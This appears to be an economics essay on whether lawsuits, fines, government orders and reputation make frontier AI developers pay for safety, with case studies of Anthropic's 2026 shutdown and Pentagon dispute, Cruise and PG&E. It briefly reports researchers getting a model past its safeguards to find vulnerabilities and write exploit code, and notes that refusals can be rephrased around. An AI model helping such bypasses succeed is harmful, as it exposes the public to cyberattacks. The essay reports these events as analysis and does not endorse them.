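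In one respect, DuPont's case makes lawsuits look more powerful than they would be against a rare AI disaster. The plant was certain to keep polluting, so DuPont could only doubt whether it would have to pay. A frontier developer can also hope that the accident never happens. The search for rare faults lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Even if the developer were certain to pay $1 billion five years after an accident, at a discount rate of 10% the search would save it only about $6 million, a fifth of what the search costs. DuPont also knew that an incinerator would solve its problem and how much it would cost. Nobody can say with the same confidence how much safer another month of testing would make a model.

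Damages are a much stronger incentive where the harm is frequent and easy to trace. In the trials that preceded DuPont's 2017 settlement, juries awarded victims between $1.6 million and $12.5 million each. Suppose that better safeguards for conversations about self-harm cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent ten deaths. If five of the ten families would have won $12.5 million each, the safeguards save the company $62.5 million, and even a board that cared only about shareholders should pay for them. If the five awards would have been $1.6 million each, that board should refuse, because the safeguards save only $8 million.

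## What do regulation and government action add?

Regulators can fine a developer for skipping a required test even if nothing went wrong, and some can take a model off the market. Regulation could therefore avoid two weaknesses of lawsuits, the long delay and the difficulty of proving causation. How much it adds to a safety budget depends on the size of the penalties and what officials decide to punish.

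### How large are the fines?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

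Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz reports, would come to about $67 billion over a full year. For a developer of that size, the maximum fines are:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% (about $2 billion) | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
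| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.0015%, then 0.0045% | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |

Only the European fine could change a budget by itself. The search for rare faults in the earlier example costs $30 million, and would pay for itself if it made a $2 billion fine 1.5 percentage points less likely. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so avoiding it would justify spending no more than that on precautions, even if the fine were otherwise certain. The American fines are small even for the smallest companies these duties cover, since $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

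The European figure is a ceiling, and the Commission may fine a developer much less. The figure is also a share of the previous year's revenue, which helps a fast-growing company. If revenue triples in a year, a fine of 3% of last year's revenue is only 1% of this year's.

The state laws may still affect spending in other ways. Directors of Delaware companies must not knowingly break the law just because the fine is small, and a victim's lawyer can quote a published safety framework in court. But SB 53 also penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less in its framework.

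### Losing permission to sell

The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe provided a fifth of that $67 billion in revenue and the Commission kept the developer's models off the market for three months, the developer would lose about $3.4 billion in sales. That is well above the largest possible fine, though the developer would save some running costs.

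The United States has already shown how quickly this can happen, using a power not designed for AI safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

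On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials later allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

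Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day that quarter. If the shutdown cost it a tenth of that revenue, it lost roughly $230 million over 18 days, equal to about 230 maximum fines under SB 53. The loss may have been smaller, because the models were only three days old and customers could go back to older ones. The forecasting company FutureSearch kept its middle estimate of Anthropic's valuation near $1.1 trillion throughout. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and recovered to about $720 billion afterwards.

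DuPont could discount its legal bill over three decades, but discounting did not protect Anthropic, which lost its two best models on the day of the order.

### Did the June order reward safety?

A penalty encourages care only if more careful companies are less likely to suffer it. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and that to catch dangerous requests it let the safeguards block more harmless ones than ever before. It also reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, but the government restricted none of those models.

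Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version. The White House called the bypass "very serious" but kept its evidence classified, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could make Anthropic slow down. The government may have known something that justified treating Fable 5 differently. But if Anthropic is right, the order punished it for a weakness its rivals shared, and spending more before the launch might not have helped.

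The order led to more safety work. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also interrupts routine coding more often. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might also make OpenAI hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar one.

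Fear of government action could lead a developer to spend heavily on testing, but it could equally lead the company to spend on better relations with officials. A published standard is much easier to plan for than an order that arrives three days after a release and rests on secret evidence. A company that faces the risk of such an order may reasonably decide that good relations with Washington are worth more than another month of tests.

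### The Pentagon dispute

An earlier conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave developers a reason to build fewer restrictions into their models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously applied publicly only to foreign companies. The Pentagon did so under two different laws, so two courts have ruled on the matter (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

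| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the designation |
| March | The Pentagon makes the designation formal and Anthropic sues; Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks one designation and Trump's order |
| August | Lin strikes down that designation, finding that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety |
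| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

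The appeals court's reasoning matters more to other developers than the vote. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also treated the company's safeguards as evidence of the risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

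The Pentagon also argued on safety grounds that a model that stopped working during an operation could get people killed. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A court can let the buyer settle that disagreement, but a developer that wants military contracts has a financial incentive to make its restrictions easy to remove.

Anthropic's refusal cost it a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone were at risk. He said the loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if other customers read the government's orders broadly. Anthropic was asking a judge for urgent help at the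 time, so it had good reason to stress the danger. By September, it said the designation had already cost it billions.

The wide gap between Rao's two estimates comes from customers outside the government. Hegseth had ordered military contractors to do no business with Anthropic, but Lin blocked the order. Even a narrower ban affects companies that build on Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, which makes design software, warned investors that the dispute could hurt its sales to federal agencies. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection.

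Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic standing up to the Pentagon. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the stand helped persuade people that the company was trustworthy. It may have, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Within four months, the government penalized the same company once because its model refused too much and once because users could get around its refusals. A developer could try to satisfy both demands with a model that complies with officials' requests but whose refusals other users can't get around. Some of the work on such a model would protect the public, and the rest would protect the company from the government.

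### Leaving prevention to others

Supporters of the business case often say that companies should invest in safety now to avoid stricter rules later. A disaster could indeed bring heavy regulation. Trout writes that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. But this means that one company's care also benefits its competitors, which creates a collective action problem.

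Suppose there are five similar frontier developers, and an accident at any of them would lead to rules costing each one $600 million. Each can run the $30 million search for rare faults, which saves the company $20 million of its own expected losses, as before. By making an accident one percentage point less likely, the search now also saves each of the five $6 million in expected regulatory costs. The result for any one developer depends on what the other four do:

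| | The other four search | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| It searches | Gains $20 million | Loses $4 million |
| It does not search | Gains $24 million | No change |

Whatever the others do, the developer is $4 million better off if it doesn't search. If all five reason this way, none of them searches, and each gives up a $20 million gain.

The problem is smaller when one company has much more to lose than the others. If new rules would cost the market leader $1.2 billion, the search saves it $32 million in total, so it is worth running alone. A careful developer may also find new rules cheaper to follow because it already does what they require. Both are reasons for a leading company to spend more, though they depend on lawmakers writing rules that resemble its existing practice.

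A law that made all five run the search would leave each $20 million better off, so a board that cared only about shareholders should support it. Anthropic made a similar request after the June shutdown, when it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also began drafting a common way to rate the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A voluntary standard would help less than a law, since a company can sign it and leave the expensive parts to its competitors.

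### Lobbying instead

Developers can also try to prevent new rules without making an accident less likely. In the example, the rules would cost the five companies $3 billion in total, so a joint $125 million campaign would pay for itself if it made them just over four percentage points less likely.

That is a realistic budget. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By comparison, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024. SB 53's fines are too small to justify raising $125 million, so the donors are presumably concerned about laws that could restrict their business more.

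New York's RAISE Act illustrates how a restriction on releasing models could cost a developer far more than a fine. The version that legislators passed in 2025 had fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed with legislators cut the fines and dropped the prohibition. Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, so lobbying doesn't fully explain the changes. For a developer with $67 billion in revenue, a $9 million cut in the maximum fine for a first violation is trivial, but the freedom to release a model could be worth billions.

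Defeating a law benefits every developer, so lobbying has a collective action problem too. It is easier to solve than the one in safety spending, because companies can pool their money in a trade association or political group and see who has paid. They can't easily check whether a rival has looked for rare faults.

Companies can also use political spending to support regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. In the five-company example, a developer that spent $15 million to secure a law requiring every company to search would still have a net gain of $5 million.

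## Does a reputation for safety pay?

Customers can punish a careless developer by buying from someone else, lenders by charging more for credit, and employees by quitting, all without a court or regulator. If the developer stands to lose enough this way, its board has good reason to pay for safety even where the fines are trivial.

### How to put a price on lost trust

Nobody can observe a reputation directly, so economists estimate its loss from share prices. In an event study, they compare a company's return in the days around bad news with the return they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved. The difference is the abnormal return. They convert it into dollars and subtract what the company has to pay:

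$$R = L - (F + D + C)$$

Here *L* is the abnormal fall in market value, *F* is fines, *D* is damages, *C* is the cost of repairs and *R* is the lost reputation.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion sees its shares fall 4% on a day when similar shares fall 1%. The abnormal fall is 3%, or $300 million. If fines, damages and repairs come to $250 million, investors expect the company to lose the other $50 million because people trust it less.

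Because *R* is whatever remains, any error in the other numbers becomes an error in *R*. If investors feared a much larger fine than the company eventually paid, the method counts the extra fall in the share price as lost reputation. If rumours had already pushed the price down, the method misses part of the loss.

### Pollution and fraud

The 2005 pollution study by Karpoff and colleagues is the best-known use of this method on harm to outsiders. They examined 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured the change in share price over the two days around the first press report of each. Reports of an allegation cut share values by an average of 1.69%, and reports of formal charges by 1.58%.

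The study documents fines for 148 of the events. Where data on penalties were available, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average cost of compliance and clean-up was $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars. These legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, more than the average 0.62% fall in share value, so none of the fall could be attributed to lost reputation. Without the cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Share prices tended to fall more when fines and damage awards were larger, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

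Newer data are even less encouraging. Brady and colleagues found that share prices fell less after violations than they used to. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

Fraud is very different. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed all 585 American companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, which divides up roughly as follows:

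| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investors correct the inflated price | $93 million |
| Expected fines and settlements | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | $253 million |

The loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined. This loss was larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, promises that customers and suppliers rely on but could not easily enforce in court.

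False accounts do a company much more damage than a poisoned river because the people who trade with it punish it for harm to themselves, which changes what they expect from their next deal. A lender who learns that a company lied about its profits has to wonder what else it lied about, and will charge more for the next loan. But a customer who learns that a paint company polluted a river two states away can go on buying its paint at no extra risk.

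The comparison is imperfect because fraud is deliberate and pollution may be accidental, so investors could be reacting to dishonesty and not to who got hurt. The British study by Armour and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it found the same gap between harm to customers or investors and harm to third parties among financial firms under the same regulators. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that the firms had simply lost profits from practices the regulator made them stop. In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

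*Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (2025) found no stock market effect from accusations of human rights abuse. It tested whether share prices responded differently depending on press coverage, clear blame, the involvement of campaign groups or attention on social media, which might make distant victims more visible.

For a frontier developer's safety budget, the identity of the victims can matter more than the size of the fine. Take the search for rare faults, which costs $30 million and makes an accident one percentage point less likely. Suppose the accident would bring $400 million in legal penalties, and that harm to customers would cost the developer 7.5 times as much again in lost reputation:

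| | Customers are hurt | Strangers are hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | $400 million | $400 million |
| Lost reputation | $3 billion | None |
| Expected saving from the search | $34 million | $4 million |
| Does the search pay for itself? | Yes | No |

The multiple comes from cases of accounting fraud and is probably too high for an honest mistake in a model. With a lower multiple, the search might cost more than it saves, even when customers are hurt.

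### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, with larger falls at small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy lowered prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. The older studies would predict roughly this order. An inaccurate service hurts the customer paying for it, while an unfair one often hurts someone else, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

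In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss of 21%. But they studied only five American firms, so one disaster can dominate the average, and the estimate is too unreliable to use in setting a safety budget.

Research on cyberattacks gives another reason for caution. For years, event studies found that reported attacks hurt share prices. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* looked at incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for higher share-price volatility around such events and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together.

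It is also hard to choose a company to compare the developer with. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel sends AMD's shares up, an industry index that includes AMD is no longer a neutral benchmark, and Intel's fall looks larger than it was. An AI accident could produce the opposite error if it made investors fear for every developer. The index would fall, and the developer responsible would appear to have lost very little.

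The problem is worse for larger companies. An ordinary day's movement in Anthropic's share price would mask the entire $2 billion loss from the accident in the earlier example. So an event study that detects no reputational loss at a giant developer doesn't show that its reputation is worth nothing. The loss could be too small to distinguish from normal price movements and still be enough to pay for a lot of testing.

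### The price of looking careless

Investors may also mark down a company's shares for risk before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the share prices of American companies around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted the companies by ESG score, which rates how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. Over roughly the next two weeks, the worst-rated fifth lost 2.9% relative to what market movements would predict, and the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The link between ratings and returns was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and came mainly from the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security.

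Their model gives the chance of an AI-related disaster at a company as

$$p = p_0 + \eta\, z\,(1-s)^2$$

where *p*₀ is the risk without any AI, *z* is how heavily the company uses AI, *s* is how well it manages social risks on a scale from 0 to 1, and *η* sets the size of the effect. Because of the square, the first improvements matter most. Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the last term from 0.64 to 0.25, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.04. The share prices had a similar pattern. The worst-rated fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but the differences among the better-rated groups were too small to be statistically significant.

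Investors seem to penalize the worst companies without rewarding the best ones much, so a company may gain little from them by being the safest in its industry. However, the study excludes technology companies, so it covers businesses that use AI rather than those that build it.

Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for well-rated and badly rated companies, but options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for the badly rated ones. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return from badly rated companies for bearing the risk of a disaster. If they are right, safety makes capital cheaper. If a developer raised $10 billion from investors who wanted one percentage point less in return, it would need to earn them $100 million less a year.

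The same evidence can also be read less favorably to safety. From January 2023 to December 2024, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the best-rated ones returned about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for risk. Investors may also have overreacted to ChatGPT, or the badly rated companies may have done well in those years for other reasons. Under any of these explanations, a shareholder who bought the badly rated companies after the initial fall had little financial reason to object to their carelessness.

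### Do business customers pay for safer models?

A business will pay for safety that saves it money. Say an insurer uses a model to process a million claims a year, and each error costs $40 to fix. A model that gets 0.3% of claims wrong instead of 0.5% saves the insurer $80,000 a year, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more per year for it. But the insurer saves almost nothing when the model's developer stops fraudsters from using the model.

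Sales figures are poor evidence of how much buyers pay for either kind of safety. Anthropic's managers credit its safety record with attracting business customers, and the company appeals to them on the same grounds in its prospectus. But a bank that chooses Claude gets its coding ability, price, reliability and safeguards together. Measuring what the safeguards are worth to the bank would require offering it the same model without them, at a discount. Some customers might prefer that version, since stricter safeguards also block harmless requests.

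Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) cites an estimate by Burson, which advises companies on their reputations, that companies with the strongest reputations earn nearly 5% more in unexpected shareholder returns. The estimate isn't specific to safety, and Burson has a commercial interest in showing that reputation pays. Rising profits also tend to improve a company's reputation, so strong performance may cause the good reputation rather than result from it.

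### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost the trust of its regulators after one of its cars injured a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit the woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the Cruise car failed to detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

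The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems cut out that part. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company gave the regulator the video the same day, but did not correct its account in another report ten days after the crash.

California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars. Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and that the company cut 24% of its staff. EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, which called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

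Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the law firm found Cruise's employees had not intended to deceive regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Cruise's formal admission to prosecutors deserves more weight than the findings of a firm it hired.

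Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* reports that the road safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million. The suspension cost Cruise far more than these small fines, because a robotaxi company has very little to sell if it can't run driverless cars.

For more than a year, GM's executives insisted that Cruise's robotaxis would soon return (Mathews, 2024). In December 2024, GM stopped funding them. Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 and less than $500 million in revenue.

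Cruise lost much of that $10 billion before the crash, so lost trust can't account for all of it. GM blamed the closure on the time and money needed to expand the business, and on growing competition. Its shares rose about 3% after it announced the decision, which would save it over $1 billion a year. The crash probably hastened the end of a business that was already in trouble. Still, Cruise's main rival, Waymo, was expanding to new cities at the time, so the public and the regulators had not turned against robotaxis in general.

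Cruise fits the rule that companies' reputations suffer little when they hurt strangers, because it was brought down by regulators it had to deal with every day, rather than by passengers refusing to ride. The regulators relied on Cruise's reports to decide whether its cars belonged on the road, and Cruise gave them a false one. A frontier developer that misled the officials testing its models would be taking the same risk, at least where those officials can stop a release.

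Cruise's leaders also cared deeply about their reputation, but this did not make them more careful. In a detailed summary of the law firm's report, Luu quotes its finding that they were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that their car had caused the crash. They publicized the other driver's role and left out what their own car did next.

### Visible and hidden safety

*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) notes that the benefits of publishing environmental information tend to go to companies perceived as good performers, and that investors may even penalize a company for revealing a poor record. A reputation depends on what people can see, so a developer who wants to be known for safety has reason to spend on visible safety work.

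Customers can see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request by asking it how to make a poison, although a determined attacker might still get the answer by rephrasing the question. They can also see a safety certificate, but it may confirm only that the company follows a written procedure, not that the procedure catches dangerous faults. Published safety reports contain real information, though the developer usually chooses the tests. Customers see much less of the protections against model theft, the monitoring of criminal accounts, or the weeks engineers spend on searches for faults that turn up nothing.

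Customers, like boards, can learn little from a few years without an accident. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, or careless, with a 3% chance. After a year without an accident, the buyer should raise the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 50.3%. Even after an accident, there would be a 40% chance that the developer was careful but unlucky. In the running example, the $30 million search lowers the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 2%, a difference the customer would hardly notice.

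In economic theory, competition should push AI developers to publish their safety test results. If safe developers publish, buyers should assume the worst about any developer that stays silent, so the next-safest developer publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on. This makes Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests appealing, but car buyers can compare cars because someone puts them all through the same crash. AI developers could evidently keep selling their models without publishing comparable results. According to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a summary of Stanford University's annual review of AI, most frontier models had no reported results on the standard tests of fairness, security and human control, and only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of them.

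Publishing bad results can also backfire. A developer that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find some, and news coverage will name that developer, while a rival that did not look has nothing to report. Unless readers know how hard each company searched, the more careful one can easily appear more dangerous.

The press covers some AI risks more closely than others. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of AI harm into 14 themes, and some themes have gained a share of the coverage while others have lost it. A developer guided by its reputation would move money towards the risks reporters were writing about that year, whether or not those were the most dangerous.

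Visible safety still has value. A refusal can stop a careless or impulsive person, and a public report gives outside researchers something to check. The problem arises when a developer has $30 million left and must choose between a well-advertised certificate and the search for rare faults. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, warns of where such choices can lead. Its report on preparing for serious AI incidents includes the complaint that response capacity "exists on paper only".

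### Who can see the hidden work?

Some of the people a developer most needs to impress, its own researchers, can see much of the safety work that outsiders can't. They know whether managers read their test results, how much computing power the safety team gets, and which warnings the company ignored before a release. Many could quickly find another job. If a hundred researchers would each accept $300,000 a year less to work for a developer they believed was careful, that developer would save $30 million a year, enough to pay for the search for rare faults.

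There is some evidence for this advantage. Safety-minded researchers have left OpenAI to start competitors, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to complaints that outsiders could not have made with the same authority. But some employees joined for the mission and others for the shares, and a developer can replace a researcher who leaves over safety with one who is less concerned about it.

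Large customers can also check a developer's marketing claims. A bank can run a model on thousands of its own cases before it signs, demand test results in confidence, and require the developer to report security failures. Over months of use, it will also learn whether the model does what the salesperson promised. No contract can list everything a model must never do, so the bank has to rely on the kind of implicit promise that made lost reputation more expensive in the fraud study. A developer that lied to such customers about its safeguards could lose a lot of money, even if the accident that exposed the lie hurt only people who weren't its customers.

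But the bank will mostly check for risks to itself. It has good reason to test whether a model leaks account details, but little reason to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some safety work, such as stopping models from breaking into computers, protects both the bank and the public. When a danger doesn't affect paying customers, the developer's own staff are the most likely to notice that safety work is missing, and they can reward a careful employer only if they are willing to turn down better-paid jobs elsewhere.

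## What did wildfire liability do to PG&E?

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) sells electricity and gas across most of northern and central California. After its equipment started wildfires in 2017 and 2018, it faced about $30 billion in potential claims and filed for bankruptcy. The case is a good test of whether liability makes companies safer, because few companies have had a stronger legal reason to protect third parties. California holds utilities strictly liable for property damage from their equipment, the industry had known for years that power lines start fires, and investigators can often trace a fire to one broken part.

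Power lines start only a small fraction of California's wildfires, but those fires are especially destructive, according to *Climate change and utility wildfire risk* (Wara, Mastrandrea and Macomber, 2024). The lines tend to fail in hot, dry winds, when firefighters can do little, and they run close to where people live. By 2024, fires started by power lines accounted for 62% of the buildings lost in the state's 20 most destructive fires.

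### What PG&E stood to lose before 2017

PG&E had already had one disaster in September 2010, when one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. State-ordered audits later found that over 15 years the company had collected more than $100 million from customers for gas safety and operations and used it for other purposes, including profits and bonuses. In 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's prices and safety, imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on shareholders. A federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies the next year, and a judge fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years.

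So PG&E's managers knew what an accident could cost. But more than half of the penalty went to work on gas pipelines, and the company's electrical business fell behind on clearing trees from its lines. William Alsup, the judge who supervised PG&E's probation, complained in 2019 that the company had paid out $4.5 billion in dividends over five years while neglecting tree clearing.

The way California sets electricity prices gave managers some reason to spend less on maintenance. The commission lets a utility charge customers for its expected running costs without a profit, and for its capital investments plus a profit. Shareholders therefore earn money from a new power line for decades but nothing from a repair crew. For many kinds of maintenance, a utility that spends less than the commission allowed can also keep the difference for its shareholders until its prices are next reset.

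Liability for fire damage was supposed to have the opposite effect. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California's utilities must pay for property damage they cause, even without proof of negligence. The doctrine grew out of the rule that a government must compensate people when it damages their property for a public purpose. Courts extended it to private utilities, partly because a utility could spread the cost over all its customers instead of leaving a few homeowners to bear it. People who sue over deaths and injuries still have to prove negligence.

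The argument about spreading costs assumed that the commission would let utilities raise their prices to pay for fires. In November 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric do this. The utility had paid $2.4 billion over three 2007 fires and asked to charge customers for the $379 million it hadn't recovered from insurers or other companies. The commission found that the utility had not managed its equipment prudently, so shareholders had to pay.

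For shareholders, then, the expected loss from a fire is

$$p \times q \times L$$

where *p* is the chance of the fire, *q* is the chance that the commission will judge the utility imprudent, and *L* is the damage that insurance doesn't cover. A homeowner gets strict liability, but shareholders face something closer to negligence, with the commission as judge. If *q* is 40%, a fire that does $1 billion of uninsured damage costs shareholders an expected $400 million and customers the other $600 million.

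PG&E's own experience before 2017 also made *L* look manageable. Its lines started the 2015 Butte fire, which burned more than 900 buildings and cost the company about $1.1 billion, but insurance covered most of it. A board that looked only at past fires would have had no reason to expect a $30 billion bill.

### The fires

In October 2017, fires in the wine country north of San Francisco killed 44 people. State investigators blamed PG&E's equipment for most of the major fires but traced the deadliest, the Tubbs fire, to a private electrical system.

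On 8 November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower that was almost a century old. The live line it had been holding came loose and threw sparks into dry grass. The Camp fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E had warned customers in the area that it might cut their power because of high winds, then decided not to. (Its shutoff plan at the time probably would not have covered that high-voltage line anyway.)

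PG&E's shares were worth about $70 in September 2017. They fell below $10 in mid-January 2019, after the company announced that it would file for bankruptcy, but had partly recovered by the time it filed on 29 January. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It was fined about $3.5 million, roughly 1/7,000 of what it agreed to pay in civil settlements. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

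A new hook would have cost almost nothing. Inspecting the old towers closely enough to find the worn hooks would have cost more, but PG&E could have charged customers for most of the work. This small and largely reimbursable expense would have saved shareholders billions of dollars, yet state investigators found that PG&E had not sent anyone up that tower since at least 2001. Liability can make a precaution profitable, but a company will only act on that if someone there notices it.

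### Who bore the loss?

PG&E settled for $25.5 billion: $13.5 billion for fire victims, $11 billion for insurers that had already paid homeowners, and $1 billion for local governments. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the insurers and governments received only cash. The victims' settlement was half cash and half PG&E shares, which went into a trust.

Compensation for people who had lost their homes in PG&E's fires now depended on the company's share price. *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*, written in 2021, put the shares at around $10, but the victims' trust needed a price of about $14 to reach the promised $13.5 billion. By the end of that June, the trust had paid out only 3.2% of the total. Two weeks later, a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Dixie fire, and victims of the earlier fires had to worry that the new one would reduce their compensation.

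The shares recovered, and the trust sold the last of them in December 2023. Its assets came to just over $14 billion, slightly more than promised in the settlement, but the settlement itself was too small to pay victims in full. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) awarded victims $19.57 billion and had paid $13.96 billion by the end of October 2026. Its final payment, on 14 October, brought each victim's total to 71.25% of the award. The unpaid $5.6 billion averages about $84,000 per eligible claimant.

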